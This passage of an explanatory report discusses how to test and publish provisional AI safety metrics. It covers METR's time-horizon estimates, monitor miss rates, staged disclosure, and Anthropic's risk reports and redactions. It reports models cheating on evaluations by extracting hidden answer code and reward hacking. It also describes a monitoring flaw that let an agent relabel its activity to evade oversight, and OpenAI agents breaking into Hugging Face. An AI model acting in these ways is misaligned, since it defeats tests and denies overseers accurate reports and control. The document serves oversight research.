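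METR (2026) also examined how the estimate depends on its methods, and found that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that seem longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

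In another experiment, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, and the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Since a model's time horizon can fall when it gets better at easy tasks, small differences in time horizon shouldn't be used to decide which of two models is ahead.

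How evaluators score cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
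|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it for work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest value from these treatments is about 24 times the lowest, a much larger spread than the standard interval suggests, because that interval leaves out uncertainty about the scoring rule.

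METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. Using this other evidence was sensible, though some of it came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

GPT-5.4, an earlier model, had a similar problem. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first result would have put its time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator can test for this problem by calculating the result under every defensible scoring rule. If the choice of rule changes the conclusion, the evaluator should include either all the results in the headline or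 none of them.

### Scoring how ready a method is

Running all six checks on every candidate metric would be expensive, so a developer or regulator might first want a rough idea of which are worth testing. Davies and Bearman used a 1 to 5 scale of technology readiness when choosing their indicators of chain-of-thought monitorability. A score of 1 means no measurement method exists, and 5 means a validated, standardised method is available. They also scored each candidate on four other qualities, including how much it would reveal and whether outsiders could verify it.

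This scale's main limitation is that the people proposing the indicators also assigned the scores. In the first version of the paper, one author scored the candidates and the other reviewed the scores. Outside researchers judged whether the top scores seemed reasonable, but did not score the candidates independently. The scale also defines only 1 and 5, so two careful people could disagree about whether a method deserves a 2 or a 4. Davies and Bearman acknowledge both problems and call the precise rankings indicative.

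The scores can also go out of date. The November version of the paper replaced its proposed measure of readability but left the scoring substantively unchanged. Independent raters and a definition for each number would help, but even a well-founded 5 would only mean that a good method exists. A developer could still apply that method to too few cases or use a poor grader.

### A sample advancement test

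The invented developer could set the following test for moving its miss rate from restricted disclosure to a provisional public figure. The developer wants to use the miss rate for one decision, whether to add safeguards if a future model's rate is 10 points higher than model A's.

| Check | Condition | Result for model A |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Standard deviation of no more than 2 points over five runs | Met (1.4 points) |
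| Sampling error | Enough independent scenarios for 80% power to detect a rise from 12% to 22% (about 220 per model) | Not met (150) |
| Grader error | Correcting the grader's mistakes moves the rate by no more than 2 points | Not met (3.8 points) |
| Harness and budget | A second harness and a doubled budget each move the rate by less than 5 points | Not yet tested |
| Room on the scale | At least five confirmed misses | Probably met (about 12) |
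| Independent evidence | The miss rate on 100 actions written by an outsider is within 10 points of the developer's | Not met on the first 40 (23 points) |

These limits are illustrative, and a different decision would need different ones. The developer must set them before seeing the results, because otherwise it could relax whichever condition its metric had failed. It should also fix its wording in advance, as *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* did. That study would describe a result as indicating an increase or reduction only if the interval excluded zero, and would otherwise report just the range. It also stated the expected precision with its 48 scenarios, about ±9 points overall and ±16 for each part of the test.

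Model A's figure is not ready. The developer can fix the second and third failures with 70 more scenarios and some human reading. The last failure is more serious because it suggests that the team's own scenarios are too easy. Until they are harder, the developer should publish only a description that includes the outside evaluator's result. The outside evaluator should confirm any later pass, and the developer should set a date for the next attempt.

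If the metric did pass, the developer could use it to report a 10-point rise but still not to rank models A and B, partly because smaller differences take more scenarios to detect. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. About 220 scenarios per model are enough to detect a 10-point rise, while the 4-point gap between A and B needs about 880.

The other reason is that some errors largely cancel when a developer compares its own models using the same scenarios, harness and grader. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of caught actions for both models, both rates are too high, but the difference between them is nearly right. These errors may not cancel when two developers use different graders.

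METR's measure has the same strength. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the long-run trend, because later models reached hours. METR also advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Errors shared by two results cancel out in a comparison only if they are the same size in both. If a new model produces logs that the grader often misreads, the miss rate could jump by 10 points even though the monitor is no worse. The team should read a sample of the logs before announcing even a large change.

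## Publishing a description first and giving the figures to selected readers

The hypothetical developer can't publish its miss rate yet, but it can tell the public that the monitor did much worse on an outsider's harmful actions than on the developer's own. It can also give the figures to a few people who can test them. For these steps to achieve much, the description must be specific enough that it could be wrong, and the selected readers must be able to tell others what they found.

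### What a description has to include

A useful description gives outsiders enough to disagree with. It needs eight pieces of information.

| What the developer states | What an outsider can then challenge |
|---|---|
| What the metric measures | Whether that property matters for safety |
| How the developer tested it | Whether the tasks, grader and harness suit the claim |
| Which models it tested, and when | Whether the finding applies to the models now in use |
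| The direction and rough size of the finding | Whether later figures fit it |
| Its confidence, with reasons | Whether the evidence justifies that much confidence |
| Evidence that points the other way | Whether the developer has dismissed it too easily |
| The decision that the finding affected | Whether the developer acted on its own result |
| When a figure is due | Whether the developer is stalling |

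Readers learn very little from a description that omits the rough size of the result, because "some harmful actions" could mean 1% or 60%. A phrase such as "fewer than one in five" is enough. The developer can state its confidence on a scale like the IPCC's. By the due date, it can publish either a figure or the reason the metric isn't ready.

Here is a weak description of the monitor's results on model A:

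> We extensively test the systems that monitor our AI agents, including with outside experts. In these tests, our monitor caught the large majority of harmful actions. We found some areas to improve and are still strengthening our safeguards.

The paragraph is accurate. The developer and the outside evaluator wrote 190 harmful actions, and the monitor caught 158 of them, or 83%. But combining the two sets hides the most important result, and the wording could stay the same if the monitor had caught 70% or 99%.

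A stronger version is longer:

> Our monitor is a model that reads our agents' logs and flags harmful actions. In October 2026 we tested how often it misses them. We wrote 150 scenarios, instructed model A to do something harmful in each one, and used another model to grade the results. The monitor missed fewer than one in five. An outside evaluator then wrote 40 harmful actions without seeing ours, and the monitor missed between a fifth and a half of them. We are now fairly confident that our scenarios are too easy. We have very little idea how often the monitor would miss an agent that was trying to hide, because we have not tested one. Our grader also marks some caught actions as missed, so the monitor's true miss rate on our scenarios may be lower than we measured. Because of the outside result, model A now needs a person's approval to delete files or change access permissions. The evaluator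 has our figures and logs. By 31 March 2027 we will publish either a provisional miss rate or the reasons why it is not ready.

The description contains no percentages, but readers can still challenge most of it. A security researcher could object that 40 actions from one evaluator don't cover the ways an agent might evade a monitor. A customer could ask why the approval rule covers deleting files but not sending them elsewhere. If the first published figure is 4%, anyone can ask what happened to the evaluator's 40 actions, since 4% of 40 isn't a whole number.

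### How Anthropic summarised a staff survey

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 shows how a description can fail. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR examined the survey in detail in its review, published in May 2026.

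According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around the model). Anthropic summarised the answers in one sentence, which began "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold".

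The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers estimates of both 1% and 45%. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, and few readers would call that a very low risk.

Five of the 16 had originally given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

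One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted the missing answer as a no in its summary. METR wrote that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

METR also criticised Anthropic's framing of the survey. In the title and opening line, Anthropic told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4 for AI research, a level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the table containing the crucial question, it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

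METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Evidence from public use may not be available for later models, because nobody outside the company can collect months of experience with a model that the developer uses only internally.

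METR wrote two versions of its review and recommends the original, which lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated version drops that complaint because METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to disclose the missing answer and to describe the improvements to scaffolding as "modest", as the survey had. These revisions would make the summary accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

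Anthropic could have fixed the summary in a few sentences. Eleven of 16 staff initially put the chance below 50%. Four more did so after the company contacted them, and one never answered directly. The survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance. The system card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed the five higher answers, so a reader could have found most of this information by comparing the two documents. For future surveys, METR suggested an option such as "<1% chance", more respondents, neutral wording and information on how long each person had used the model.

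### Sorting information by who should see it

METR learned about the missing answer only because Anthropic answered its questions privately. Someone with only the public description could not have found this fault. Such faults are the main argument for restricted disclosure, in which a developer gives named readers the figures or evidence that it withholds from everyone else.

The developer then has to decide what to give each reader. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes a way to decide this for tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

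| Tier | Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full accounts of possible attacks, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | People responsible for guarding against the risk | Exploitable weaknesses in particular models, training data and private datasets |

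An item's tier can depend on the result. Developers would normally name the model they tested, but not if doing so would help attackers find an unfixed weakness. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months, more people can be told about it.

The Forum sorts information by how dangerous it is, which can give the opposite result from sorting it by how reliable it is. Under the Forum's tiers, a developer would usually publish a model's accuracy on a private biology test and share the detailed methods only with trusted readers. For an immature metric, outsiders need the methods before the accuracy figure. A developer with a new biological test has to consider both danger and reliability for each item, and may find that neither the figure nor the full method is ready for the public. It can still publish the general method and the test's main weaknesses.

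Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted developers to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only the overall risk level. This is sensible, since a reassuring claim needs more scrutiny and more of the information about a dangerous model should be withheld. But if a developer publishes ten pages about one model and a single paragraph about the next, readers can guess that the second model crossed a threshold.

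The tiers also combine safety and commercial reasons for restricting information. The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include misuse and "proprietary concerns", and its members are the companies that own the data. A regulator that adopted the tiers should ask for the reason behind each restriction, because trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold information from the regulator, even if it may justify withholding it from competitors.

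### Confidential reports and industry totals

Commercial sensitivity is the main obstacle to many measurements of how far companies have automated their own research. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 such metrics in March 2026, ranging from benchmark scores and staff surveys to lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. For four of these metrics, they recommended that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly with only industry-wide totals or averages made public.

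The first of these is how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The second is the number and severity of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The other two are how a company divides its computing power among research activities and what share of its research spending goes to computing. That share could rise because machines are doing more of the work, or because chips cost more.

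Industry totals keep individual companies' figures private, but they can hide too much. Suppose five developers report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 subversion incidents. The total is 50 and the average is 10, which doesn't describe any of them, and the public can't tell that one company had 80% of the incidents. If the regulator also published the highest count without naming the company, readers would at least know that the incidents were concentrated. With only two developers, each could work out the other's count by subtracting its own from the total.

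The regulator would still have to find out what the figure of 40 means. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to define a subversion incident and build the systems to detect one. The company with 40 incidents might have the worst models or the best detection, and a public ranking would damage its reputation either way. A regulator with the individual reports can ask the company which explanation is right, and can also tell whether the other four companies looked for incidents at all.

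Confidential reporting can also reduce selective publication. One of the 14 metrics, which is close to the monitor's miss rate, measures how often a company's oversight systems catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research. Chan and colleagues expect that companies with high detection rates might publish them selectively to show how mature their oversight is. Anthropic already publishes one measure of automation voluntarily, its R&D Automation Index, but readers learn nothing from a voluntary figure about companies that don't publish. If every developer had to report privately, the regulator would see the bad results too.

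### Evaluators inside the company

A regulator that receives only a company's figures has to trust the way the company produced them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Nuclear, banking and food regulators already use on-site inspectors.

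In the first trial of this access, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents. One flaw was that monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. By changing a single setting, an agent could relabel its activity and avoid the monitor completely. A miss rate would not have revealed this, because it counts only harmful actions in the logs that a monitor receives. The developer in the example could accurately report a miss rate of 7% even if many of its agents' logs never reached the monitor.

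Access can also be too limited. METR and Redwood Research later investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure after an assessment:

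1. no information about the review
2. a statement that the review took place
3. a summary report
4. a detailed report

The second level may be worse for readers than the first, because the evaluator's name lends credibility to results that nobody else can see. Charnock and colleagues recommend using the fourth level at least quarterly and including the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not acted on. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any removal affected its conclusions.

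They also recommend that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if the company does not act. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra before its release, whereas outsiders saw the detailed results only when OpenAI announced the model. An evaluator that depends on the company for future access may be reluctant to escalate, so the terms agreed in advance should protect that access.

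For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company before releasing a public one. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the public report. Each company could read about its own weaknesses in detail, while the public received findings about the industry.

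### Publishing results without names

A publisher can also release the figures without naming the models. In May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, published test results for five language models already in public use, identifying them only by colours. Several models showed expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

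The missing names mattered little for the jailbreak result because every model had the weakness, so a user of any of them could draw the right conclusion. Names matter much more when the models differ. If one of the colour-coded models had resisted the attacks, customers would have wanted to know which company to choose, and the other four companies would have felt more pressure to improve.

A month earlier, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had released version 0.5 of its AI safety benchmark with anonymous results for more than a dozen openly available chat models. It presented the release as a proof of concept and warned against using it to judge whether a model was safe. It first published grades for named models in December 2024, when it launched version 1.0, called AILuminate.

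Publishing scores without naming the models is a reasonable middle course for a new metric, because researchers can study the spread of scores without a faulty ranking hurting anyone. But the protection is weak. The MLCommons models were openly available, so a determined reader could probably have rerun the tests and matched the scores. Anonymity is also harder to maintain when only a few companies build the most advanced models. If a paper reports that "model C" can do something only one company's model can do, readers can tell which model it is.

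### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the hardest test so far of giving detailed evidence to selected readers. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

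METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

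That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that different analysis choices moved the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got a lower estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, but had otherwise continued at its old rate. Data on the unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. METR's access therefore gave it evidence about the trend that public models could not have provided.

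Staff surveys gave a far higher number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR considered such self-reports hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, a company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power. A developer that published only this figure would have badly misled its readers.

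### How the public risk report understated the speed-up

Anthropic had already written in its public August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

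According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

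The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect, but 2 was an important number. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" presented a result that was too close to call as comfortably below the threshold.

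In Anthropic's defence, the public report did admit some of the uncertainty. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. Anthropic and METR were also measuring slightly different things. As Benzinga describes it, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, while METR's doubling compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever caused the change.

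METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of that rise, the rate without it would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The full effect would be larger, because AI was already helping before October 2025. So METR's doubling doesn't by itself prove that Anthropic was past a factor of two by its own definition. A description needs to define the baseline for "faster", or readers will treat different measurements as rival estimates of the same quantity.

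### What the redactions kept from readers

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

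| METR's conclusion | What the public received | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The index estimate, its interval and summaries of other evidence | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| AI probably causes most of the acceleration | The guess of about 80%, with some of the evidence from staff | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% |
| No significant bottleneck is apparent for the next 12 months | The conclusion, and METR's warning that its view had changed several times | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |

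The last of these conclusions is the hardest for outsiders to assess. They can debate the index estimate because it comes with an interval and alternative results. But whether progress will speed up further depends largely on bottlenecks such as computing power and data, and readers have only METR's word that it saw no serious ones. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

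METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helped readers see where the argument depended on something hidden. But some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, explained further in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made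 the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and said it planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The argument about a roadmap is serious, because if a particular research method had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it might double everyone's. But the same details would be valuable to competitors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. An outsider can't tell which redactions it made for safety and which for business. In its favour, Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's own risk report.

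The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been, because a company could avoid embarrassing redactions by giving evaluators less to read. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, appeared in October with no redactions, although Anthropic had the right to make them and even to veto publication. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team saw far more and could show the public a smaller share of it.

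Both of Anthropic's reasons are compatible with letting a second outside evaluator examine the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms as METR. That evaluator could make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If both estimates were about two, the public would have better grounds for trusting the result, and competitors would learn nothing new. If one was about two and the other was 1.2, readers would know that the evidence supported very different interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would give the evidence to people with the power to act on it, though they would probably still need a technical evaluator to interpret it.

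## Publishing the first figures

The developer in the monitor example promised to publish either a provisional miss rate or an explanation by 31 March 2027. Suppose it replaces its easy scenarios with 300 harder ones, 100 of them written by outsiders, and the metric passes the advancement test. The monitor misses 72 of the 300 harmful actions, or 24%. The developer can now publish the figure, but readers need to know what they can safely use it for.

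### What should accompany a provisional figure

| Item | What the developer publishes with the 24% |
|---|---|
| Status label | Provisional: still under test and open to revision |
| Interval | 19% to 29%, allowing only for chance |
| Result under another defensible scoring rule | 31% if a flag that arrives after the harm counts as a miss |
| Harness and budget | The monitor reads each log in full, and the agent gets one attempt and 2 million tokens |
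| Known faults | The agents do harm because testers tell them to, and some may recognise the test |
| Uses it cannot support | Ranking developers, or predicting how often the monitor would miss an agent trying to hide |
| Revision date | 30 September 2027, or the next model release if that comes first |

In this example, the other scoring rule gives 31%, which falls outside the interval. A reader who saw only "19% to 29%" would think 31% was unlikely, although it comes from the same 300 actions and an equally reasonable definition of a catch.

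The developer should also write a version short enough to fit in a chart or someone else's table: "Model A, 24%, provisional (19–29%; 31% if late flags count as misses). Not comparable with other developers' figures." People will sometimes still drop the warning, but they will have to delete it deliberately. On the revision date, the developer should update the figure, confirm it or withdraw it. Otherwise the figure could stay labelled "provisional" for years, as Britain's employment figures stayed labelled "in development".

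McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under this standard, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. If a model did the grading, they should also say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.

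STREAM also covers how a developer interprets its results. The developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it set these criteria before testing. It should also describe notable disagreements and say how long it had to study the results before deployment. For the monitor, the developer might write that it would not have allowed unattended use of model A if the miss rate had been above 40%, that it set this limit before testing, and that staff had nine days to examine the results. If staff had received the results the night before the launch, readers would have reason to doubt that the test could have affected the launch.

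Under the standard, developers should also document changes to existing tests. McCaslin and colleagues mention OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company rewrote ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice biology benchmark, as open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader comparing the new score with old ones could have taken a drop caused by the harder format as a sign of a weaker model. When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends giving them to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report.

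STREAM's checklist has no item for a status label or revision date, probably because a model report describes one model at one time. It also assesses only the reporting, so a poor test could meet every item if the developer described it fully. But outsiders can use the checklist to see what a developer has left out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used it to compare three reports from spring 2025.

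### How much publishers report now

*Evaluation Cards*, a paper from June 2026, contains the broadest audit of current practice. The researchers built a tool that combines public information about models, benchmarks and test runs into one record for each score, and applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
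|---|---|
| The basic settings needed to repeat a test | At least one missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| The plan and limits for tests of agents | Missing in every case |
| Documentation of each benchmark | Median of 10.7% complete |
| Results from more than one party | Missing for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark |
| Agreement between organisations reporting the same metric | Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups |

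For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and independent evaluators had reported, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the independent reports included 16.6% of them on average. Much of the missing information would be easy to report. The two settings the researchers most often found missing were the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. An evaluator has to choose both, or accept a default, before running the test.

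The audit probably undercounts the existing documentation, because it includes only what the tool could collect. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card, an automatically generated summary that supplies much of the tool's information. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, and its low score could reflect a gap in the tool's sources. The 5% threshold for disagreement also doesn't account for chance. If two evaluators each put 100 different questions to a model that gets 80% right on average, their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. These problems don't explain why developers reported fewer settings than independent evaluators did for the same models and benchmarks.

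The tool describes each benchmark in plain language for non-specialists, with fixed fields for what it measures, its main caveat and its intended readers. If the settings are missing, the tool displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It assigns no grades and sets no pass mark, which suits a provisional figure because readers could easily mistake a poor documentation grade for a poor safety grade.

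### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released a first set of figures on how far AI is taking over its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research and development done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The measure for the first of these is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic called a prototype.

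The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. The upper levels matter most for the index. The right-hand column gives an invented example in which a training program runs too slowly.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | An engineer finds the slow parts and has Claude rewrite them one at a time |
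| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | An engineer asks Claude to make the program 20% faster and reviews its work |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Claude notices that the program is slow, fixes it and installs the new version |

Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to place its work on this scale. It notes that its own models made the ratings. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

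Outsiders can't reproduce the 26% figure without Anthropic's private messages and documents. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the method with their own data and third-party validation. That would show whether the method works elsewhere, but checking Anthropic's own figure would require someone to rate the same records independently.

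Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor metrics such as these. The evaluators could compare a random sample of Claude's ratings with human ratings, or repeat the ratings with another company's model. Claude might misjudge who led a piece of work if, for example, the agent wrote a detailed account of it while the engineer made the important decisions in conversation. The other model might make the same mistake, so people should rate at least part of the sample.

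The share of work that Claude leads also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose Claude leads ten fixes that take an hour each, while a person leads one experiment that takes 90 hours. Claude then leads 91% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 10% of the hours.

The rise is more trustworthy than the level if Anthropic measured both months in the same way. A rater that wrongly promoted 5% of the lower-level work to AL4 could not have produced a share below 1% in February, so a constant error of that kind can't explain the 26%. A changing error could, and the two figures might not be comparable if Anthropic used a newer Claude to rate the August records or if agents had begun to write more of the records themselves.

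Even an accurately measured rise could exaggerate how much had changed. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of it up to AL4. Anthropic could show whether this had happened by publishing the share of work at every level and sample tasks from near the boundary. Anthropic also expects its measurements to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, so a later fall in the index wouldn't necessarily mean that Claude had become less capable of leading research.

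The oversight figures are easier to misread. Mint reports that an online monitor checked every agent action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. A low block rate could mean that the agents attempted few harmful actions, or that the monitor failed to recognise most of them. A test with planted harmful actions would be needed to distinguish the two.

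### OpenAI's perplexity series

OpenAI proposed a very different measure of progress on 22 November 2026. In the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare how well their models predict text. OpenAI already used this measure to track pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. Pretraining produces a base model, which later stages train to follow instructions or reason at length.

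A tester gives the model a text it has not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

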